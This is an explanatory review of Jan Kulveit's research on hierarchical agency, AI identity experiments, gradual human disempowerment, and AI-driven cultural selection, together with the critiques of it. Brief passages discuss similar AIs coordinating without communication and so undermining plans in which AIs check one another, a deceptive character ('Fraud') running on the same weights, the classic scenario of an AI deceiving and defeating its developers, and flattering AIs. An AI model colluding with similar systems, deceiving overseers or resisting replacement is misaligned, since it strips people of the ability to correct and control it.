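The commenter who worried about too much mathematics also asked whether the alignment of the agents at the top of the hierarchy was still the key question. Kulveit replied that the higher level need not be the more powerful one. A university's Tea Appreciation Society, for example, is a weak superagent made up of its members. This corrects a misunderstanding of "top", but the commenter could ask the same question about whichever agent is most powerful. The objection is then close to Yudkowsky's, and the answer again depends on whether any single system gets far ahead.

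Kulveit also expects the first human-level AI to be a composite, like the human mind. The commenter doubted that either is a composite, and wrote that the idea of a mind made of agents is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. Kulveit's own test, whether ascribing goals to the parts improves prediction, could settle this case by case. A different commenter warned, with examples from physics, that the rules for small parts often fail at larger scales. That counts against a theory in which companies and employees behave alike, though Kulveit's first requirement is only that they be objects of the same type.

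Economists have studied vertical relations for decades. Their principal-agent theory deals with an employer who cannot fully observe an employee and must design a contract that makes good work worthwhile. The Prague group acknowledged in 2022 that economics, sociology, political science and evolutionary biology hold partial answers. But the standard contract problem takes the employee's preferences as given, so it does not cover a company that changes what its staff want. Hyland's Oxford thesis, *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), partly addresses this gap. He models a principal who changes an agent's choices by drawing attention to some features of the options, such as a job's salary rather than its difficulty. He also proves that drawing attention in this way can never make some options the agent's favourite, even though no other option beats them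 on every feature.

### What researchers have formalised so far

The main mathematical result from Kulveit's circle is a theory of agents with limited powers of reasoning. *Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper with Kulveit as last author, presented the theory, and Hyland developed it in his thesis. Each agent has a model of what it expects to happen and a second model that gives higher probability to the futures it prefers. It chooses behaviour that brings the two models close together, subject to a penalty for departing from its habits. A free-energy equilibrium is a state in which no agent can improve this trade-off by changing only its own behaviour.

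In a game with a single round, the result is a simple formula. Agent *i* chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to

π⁰(*a*) · exp(β · *u*(*a*)),

where π⁰(*a*) is the habitual probability of the action, *u*(*a*) is its expected payoff given what the others do, and β measures how rational the agent is. Suppose an employee habitually stays late on 20% of evenings, and a bonus makes staying late worth one unit more than going home. With β = 0 the bonus has no effect. With β = 1 the employee stays late on about 40% of evenings, and with β = 3 on about 83%. As β grows without limit, the equilibria approach those of ordinary game theory, the Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

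Hyland shows that such an equilibrium always exists in one-round games. It is an open question whether one always exists in longer games where agents see only part of what is going on. His proofs also assume that the agents know the game and one another's strategies, and that their beliefs about the world stay fixed.

This is still horizontal game theory. An agent's preferences can extend to what other agents do, so a company could enter the game as a player that wants its employees to work late. But the equilibrium does not represent the company as made up of those employees. Hyland hopes the framework will help explain how a superagent emerges, and he calls the question of how a group acquires coherent beliefs and desires "largely unsolved". *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* (2026), from another group, proves that agents who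 together minimise a collective free energy must be close to a Nash equilibrium. This connects the whole with its parts, but it does not show that the group pursues sensible goals of its own, because a Nash equilibrium can be bad for every player, as when both defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

A later forum review of Kulveit's dialogue contains a small model that addresses the vertical question directly. The reviewer agreed that systems of many agents are important but was "not entirely sold" on the hierarchical frame, and preferred to ask when a set of agents counts as one. In the model, a set of agents has intent if some combination of beliefs and goals would make its joint decision the single best one. Suppose two agents can each choose heads, choose tails or flip a fair coin, and both flip. Each may have intent on its own, because flipping is the best option for an agent that wants to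 match the other and believes the other will do the opposite of any fixed choice. But the pair has no intent, because the flips produce each of the four possible results equally often, and no goal makes this average better than the best of the four. If both choose heads, the pair does have intent. The reviewer called the model extremely simplistic, but thought an answer of this type might let researchers treat a person as one agent, which would remove much of Kulveit's worry about divided principals.

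Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI for independent research, is looking for a "scale-free" theory of agency, one that applies equally at every size. He thinks of agents as coalitions of cooperating subagents. In a comment under the dialogue, he objected to the word "hierarchical" because a theory with three layers that each do something different is hierarchical but not scale-free. Coalitions usually contain smaller coalitions, as an alliance contains countries and each country contains provinces. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since Kulveit's first requirement is already that the theory be scale-free, and Kulveit was unsure of the name himself. Ngo's proposal is still a sketch that needs much more mathematics. None of this work meets all three of Kulveit's requirements, and none of it defines kindness or fair change of values.

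### Which thing is "the AI"?

In *The Pando Problem* (2025), Kulveit applied the question of parts and wholes to AI systems. The title refers to a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks that grow from one root system. Each trunk is an individual in the sense that the others survive if somebody cuts it down, but the grove is also a single organism. Kulveit argued that AI is at least as ambiguous. "The AI" may be one conversation, the trained weights that run thousands of conversations at once, or a family of models that keeps its name through many updates. It may also be a character, which is distinct from the weights that produce it. The weights that produce the helpful character Claude could also produce a sneaky one, whom Kulveit named Fraud, and with enough data a developer could probably recreate Claude's character on different weights.

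This affects safety plans in which AIs check or compete with one another, because game theory's predictions depend on who the players are. Kulveit suggested holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. A real fight is nearly impossible because one brain controls both sides. Similar AIs can coordinate even without communicating. If each expects systems like itself to act in a certain way, it can treat that as evidence about what it will do too, and act accordingly. Anthropic's price-matching agents may have done something like this.

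*The Artificial Self* (March 2026) describes six natural places to draw the boundary of an AI's identity and argues that several are viable. Kulveit and his collaborators tested this in a companion study, *Models differ in identity propensities* (2026). They gave a model a description of what it is, told it they might replace the description, and asked it to rate the possible replacements from −2 to +2. The first experiment covered 15 models from six companies, with ten trials for each combination.

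| Description | Content | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model is its trained parameters | +0.59 |
| Paraphrase | The same in different words | +0.58 |
| Character | The model is a stable pattern of dispositions | +0.58 |
| Professional | A job role, with little about identity | −0.02 |
| Research programme | Membership of a research collaboration | −0.81 |
| Directive | Rules of conduct and formatting | −0.96 |
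| Incoherent | Weights, with contradictions added | −1.72 |

The models rated Weights and its paraphrase almost identically, which suggests that they responded to meaning rather than wording. In the second experiment, 13 models rated six coherent identities on a scale from 1 to 5: a single conversation, the weights, all running copies together, the model family, the character, and the model with its tools and memory. Models that already had one of these identities chose it in 75–96% of trials. Models told only their name and that they were an AI assistant chose a different identity in 84% of trials, and 11 of the 13 then rated the character highest.

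Models from different companies differed considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the model family 4.4 and the weights only 2.6. Grok 4.1 rated the character 4.82 and the single conversation 1.18, but defended whatever identity it was given more strongly than any other model. GPT-5.2 never made "all running copies" its first choice, even when it had that identity, whereas the older GPT-4o had rated it fairly highly. Kulveit regretted this change, which he guessed came from companies training against the strange personas that had spread among users. He hopes that AIs that identify with larger wholes will help to align civilisation.

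These are answers to one question in an artificial setting, and training affects them. Anthropic, for instance, encourages its models to express uncertainty about their own nature. A follow-up, *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* (2026), shows that an identity can be stable in a model even if it contains contradictions. The ratings also don't establish how a model will act, which *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) investigates by training models on five different self-conceptions and looking for changes in behaviour.

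The phrase "one AI aligned with one principal" is therefore unclear about the AI as well as the principal. Suppose a company tells its AI to help train a successor. If the AI is its weights, it is helping to replace itself, but if it is the model family, it is helping itself continue. Similarly, a safety test of the character Claude does not show what the same weights would do as the character Fraud. A developer could avoid having to define the AI by requiring that nothing the weights can produce does serious harm, whatever the model takes itself to be. That goal is much stricter than aligning one character, and the developer would still have to predict when separate copies will act as a single agent.

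## Economies, states and cultures that no longer need people, 2025–2026

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors, argues that people might lose control of the future even if developers could make every AI do what its principal wants. A version called *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* appeared the same year at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

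1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, for two reasons. People control them openly, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to work, pay taxes, serve in armies and pass on ideas, so they do badly if they neglect them.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in nearly all these roles, which removes the need.
3. Competition punishes those who hold back. A company that keeps slower human managers loses customers to one that does not, and a state that limits AI falls behind its rivals.
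4. Open control then weakens too. Purchases count for less when people earn a shrinking share of income, and votes count for less when officials rely on AI to advise them, draft the laws and enforce them.
5. Losses in one system deepen the losses in the others. Economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change alters what voters and consumers want.
6. If this continues, people permanently lose the ability to change course, which Kulveit and his co-authors count as an existential catastrophe.

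In a hypothetical country, the government gets its revenue from taxes on wages and spending. It has selfish reasons to keep people healthy and educated, since sick or striking workers pay little tax. Over fifteen years, companies replace most of their staff with AI, and the government comes to depend on taxes on AI profits, some of which it uses to pay everyone an income. Nobody is poor, but the treasury would now lose nothing in a general strike and would go bankrupt if two AI companies left. When those companies want farmland and electricity for data centres, ministers agree. AI does most of the work of the police and the civil service, so officials can no longer stop a policy by refusing to carry it out. The payments last as long as voters insist on them, but voters learn about politics from AI systems that the same companies run.

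Countries that live on oil or gold already resemble a country that no longer needs its people, and many of them treat their citizens badly. Norway treats its citizens well on oil money, but Norwegians had built a strong democracy before they found oil, and their state still needed their work.

In this story, the treasury's AI collects taxes, the companies' AIs raise profits and lobby within the law, and each citizen's assistant answers the questions it gets. None of them seeks power, unlike the AI in the classic takeover scenario, which deceives its developers and then defeats them. People can still lose power because the AIs serve the institutions that run them, and those institutions serve people less as they need people less.

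In February 2025 Kulveit complained that people who heard the argument kept moving the problem from one system to another, as in a shell game. If automation took away people's economic power, they said, the state would redistribute income. If the state stopped responding to citizens, democratic culture would correct it. If culture drifted too, they looked to economics or government. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but the same cause weakens all three systems, and each answer puts more strain on the other two. Kulveit noticed this most among specialists in one of the three fields.

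A commenter's simpler explanation was that most people hear a short summary, think it is wrong and do not spend time on the details. The commenter expected more concentrated power and a faster takeoff than the argument assumes, and noted that people sometimes act against their local incentives. Kulveit accepts part of this, agreeing that gradual disempowerment matters most if a rapid loss of control does not come first.

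### Who would own the machines?

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepted that wages would disappear but pointed out that people would still own the machines. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to these owners of capital. If AIs earn wages, competition may push their pay down to the cost of the computing power they run on, because anyone can copy AI workers, and this would leave them nothing to save. Governments can tax anything they earn above that. A few people might become extremely rich, but humanity as a whole would keep its economic power. Davidson thought that the convincing versions of the disempowerment argument either involve misaligned AI or end with a small human elite in charge. He guessed that either of those outcomes was about ten times more likely than everyone losing power even though alignment is solved.

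Kulveit replied that both property and taxation depend on a state that enforces them, so this answer relies more on the state. Davidson asked why that reliance would be greater than it is today, when property already depends entirely on the state. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf explained that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. The same person noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in the leading AI companies. But such a restriction also excludes most AIs, so it favours rich people over poor people and does little to favour AIs over people.

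In February 2026 Kulveit broadened his reply into a criticism of economics in general. His essay *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Kulveit accuses economists of changing a few numbers in their models while holding fixed the things AI would change. They take property rights as given, though a property right is often just a row in a database and is worth only as much as the power behind it. They separate capital, which people own, from labour, which makes decisions and learns, but AI could be both. They also treat people's preferences as settled. Kulveit compares people among far more capable AIs to five-year-olds, whose parents can change what they want, often just by pointing out consequences. The law protects children from some kinds of influence, and adults may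 come to need similar protection, in which case a theory that starts from the free choices of adults would no longer apply.

Kulveit's most concrete example is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. People often cite it as a reason to expect human work to keep some value. The principle works because the better party has limited time. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still hires the assistant, because an hour of typing costs her an hour of legal fees. But an AI with too much to do can start another copy of itself. If a copy costs one cent an hour and works as well as the assistant, the assistant can charge no more than a cent an hour. The principle still holds, but nobody can live on that wage, and dealing with a slow human may cost the employer more than the work is worth.

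Kulveit also calculated that a forecast resting on ten assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, has only a 0.6% chance of holding. This is correct if the assumptions are independent and the forecast fails when any one of them is wrong, but the chance is higher if they tend to be right or wrong together. He acknowledged that some economists have considered these questions. An economist who commented under the essay agreed with him, and said that reviewers hate unfamiliar models and journal editors avoid risks.

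Restrepo (2025) reaches a conclusion close to Kulveit's using a model of an economy in which computing power can do all valuable work. In the model, wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of GDP tends towards zero. This can happen without anybody's pay falling. For example, if wages make up 60 of a GDP of 100, and growth in computing raises GDP to 10,000 while wages stay at 60, labour's share falls from 60% to 0.6%, the level Kulveit asked about in 2023. Whether people keep their influence then depends on who controls the other 99.4%.

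### Who would be in charge?

Davidson found it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies could lose power if their AIs were truthful and served them. There would be few of them, their AIs would warn them, and they could bargain with one another. Another critic thought they would not need to bargain, because shareholders and officials selfishly want to keep their power and would reject any arrangement that took it away. A commenter under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* could not tell whether Kulveit and his co-authors doubted that everyone would get an AI to represent them, or thought people would lose control even with one.

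Kulveit's replies mostly support the first reading. Companies and governments build the strongest AIs, and he expects these AIs to serve the institution rather than the person at its head. In his view, that person is often more a servant of the superagent than its master. He gave the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. English kings once had a large say in what customs officers collected, and could spend the money. Officers still collect it in the king's name, but he no longer has a real say in what they collect or how it is spent. If a government's AIs served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects that both citizens and the state would fight this. He calls an AI "aligned" if it does what its developer wants and approves, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that is not egregiously bad. He treats an AI that carried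 out the coherent extrapolated volition of humanity as a separate case.

A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave up power to keep their thrones. This history shows that a ruler can hold formal power without real power, but it looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrenders than a gradual drift.

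A defender of the paper's argument proposed a simple model of how leaders could lose control despite wanting to keep it. Two teams of people and AIs compete, and the team with more power at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. Team B does the same, but adds the condition that its people must stay in charge. The condition can only hold B back, so A survives, and A's people are no longer in charge. A critic asked why both teams could not survive. Much also depends on how far the condition slows B's growth. If A gains 1% on B every week, A is about 1.7 times as powerful after a year, and B may well survive. If A gains 10% a week, it is about 140 times as powerful after a year.

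Leaders may also give up control knowingly. Another of the paper's authors imagined a deal in which someone gets a hundred years of wealth and power, then lets an AI take over. Each person who accepts puts pressure on others to do the same. Davidson constructed a scenario with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs. In it, flattering AIs sell better than truthful ones, and people adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. Governments cannot make binding agreements, because neither side will let the other's AI inspect how its own was trained. Davidson found the scenario coherent and more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely.

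He would leave most of the work on gradual disempowerment until it starts to happen, since a gradual danger leaves time to respond and AIs could help. He also doubted that AIs would stay only slightly misaligned for years while millions of them worked on alignment. Kulveit worries that by the time later AIs are capable enough to help, weaker ones will already have changed the institutions that decide what the later ones are for.

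In the fullest academic criticism, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the paper describes a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. All the feedback in the paper makes things worse, whereas in real societies, Jedlička argues, people also notice what is happening and push back. They may even act on expectation alone, as when a rumour of bankruptcy causes a run on a sound bank. Jedlička therefore thinks the prospect of very powerful AI could cause major conflict before such AI arrives.

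This is a real gap in the argument. Workers in the imagined country might strike, but they would have to do so while their work still mattered, and their country might then fall behind its neighbours. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, gives a reason they might wait too long: governments attend to visible crises and neglect invisible structural risks. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, notes that the argument also assumes today's institutions serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If they don't, much of what follows needs re-examination.

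Kulveit has not published a detailed account of how the process would unfold, though several readers have asked for one. When a reader of his essay *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* asked for concrete examples in 2026, he listed several possibilities, nearly all of which begin with people changing their minds. People might hand over resources to AIs they see as humanity's rightful successors, or "merge" with AI and become its puppets. They might plug themselves into machines that produce pleasure and stop caring about reality. An AI-run culture might gradually restrict their freedom to prevent harm.

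### Ideas that no longer need human minds

Kulveit had worried since 2018 that AI might learn and spread ideas that do people no good. Cultural evolution is the spread, change and selection of ideas and practices as they pass between minds, and until recently all those minds were human. The Xhosa essay, from February 2026, is about what this dependence on human minds prevented. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return with better cattle and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and a year later about 40,000 people had starved. As far as Kulveit can tell, nobody believes the prophecy now, because it ruined the community that believed it.

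Beliefs that quickly ruin their believers die out because a belief lasts only if each believer wins over at least one more person on average. Suppose believers persuade two people a year. If they live normally and hold the belief for ten years, each wins over 20 people. If it ruins them within three months, each wins over half a person on average, and the belief disappears. But if AI systems pass the belief on themselves, it can keep spreading whatever happens to the believers. Kulveit expects that the most successful ideas would be those that persuade people to pay for AI to spread them further.

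A commenter objected that Kulveit's argument implies that most of the world's ideas, which have never needed Xhosa minds, should have evolved to destroy the Xhosa, yet more than nine million Xhosa are alive today. Another commenter added that ideas that can spread without people would have no particular tendency to harm them. These objections don't refute a narrower version of the argument, in which the harm comes from ideas that compete for people's money and attention.

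Davidson thought that money would protect people here too. People would own the AIs that produce culture and choose what to consume, and anyone AI exploited would visibly do badly, so others would not copy them. Kulveit answered that culture largely determines what people want. He cited Elon Musk, whose wealth, in Kulveit's opinion, has not protected him from ideas that are bad for him. Davidson replied that such ideas had mostly reduced Musk's influence, which is how he expects selection to work. Others thought that AI would need superhuman persuasive powers to do much damage. Kulveit pointed to the philosopher Will MacAskill, who has no such powers but has helped persuade many people to devote money and careers to unselfish goals.

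The outcome may depend on how much it costs to compete for attention. One commenter suggested that even if people paid for only 1% of AI-made content, that share could be about as engaging as the rest, and people might prefer it because it served their interests.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025), Kulveit examined a family of ideas that present the replacement of humanity by AI as desirable, heroic or inevitable. He thinks these ideas are false and dangerous, but in the essay he sets that aside to explain why they might spread. His explanation draws on predictive processing. People who build AI usually know the arguments that it may be disastrous but also want to think of themselves as good, and this conflict is uncomfortable. Others grieve at becoming obsolete or fear being on the wrong side of history. An idea that removes the discomfort is more likely to spread, whether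 or not it is true.

Some people already think humanity is too cruel or stupid to deserve the future, while others regard AIs as our children or compare defending humanity to racism. AI characters now spread such ideas too. Unmoderated characters tend to persist if they claim to be conscious and form bonds with users. Companies, by contrast, often train their models to deny consciousness and appear content. Kulveit thought the overall effect was unclear, and hoped that knowing about the pressure would help people resist it.

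One critic doubted that the relief of discomfort explains much, and suspected that Kulveit preferred this explanation because he already thought the beliefs were false. The explanation also fits Kulveit's own side, since people who believe they are saving humanity from AI can see themselves as heroes too. It may explain why an idea is popular, but judging whether the idea is right requires other arguments.

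AI systems select among texts as well as spreading them. In a 2025 study of "AI–AI bias" in *PNAS*, Kulveit and colleagues had language models choose between products, scientific papers and films based on descriptions, some written by people and some by AI. The models consistently favoured the options that AI had described. To check whether the AI descriptions were simply better, the researchers also asked people to choose, and people showed a weaker preference for the AI-described options.

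If AI agents do much of the buying, even a moderate bias of this sort could matter. Suppose two sellers offer equally good products, and buying agents choose the one with the AI-written description 60% of the time. That seller makes 50% more sales than the other and can spend the extra income on growth. The other seller can remove the disadvantage by having AI write its description too, but then it has to pay for AI in order to reach customers. The experiment did not include prices, reputations or repeated purchases, which might outweigh the wording in a real market. It also gives no reason to think the models were trying to help other AIs, since a preference for a familiar style would produce the same choices.
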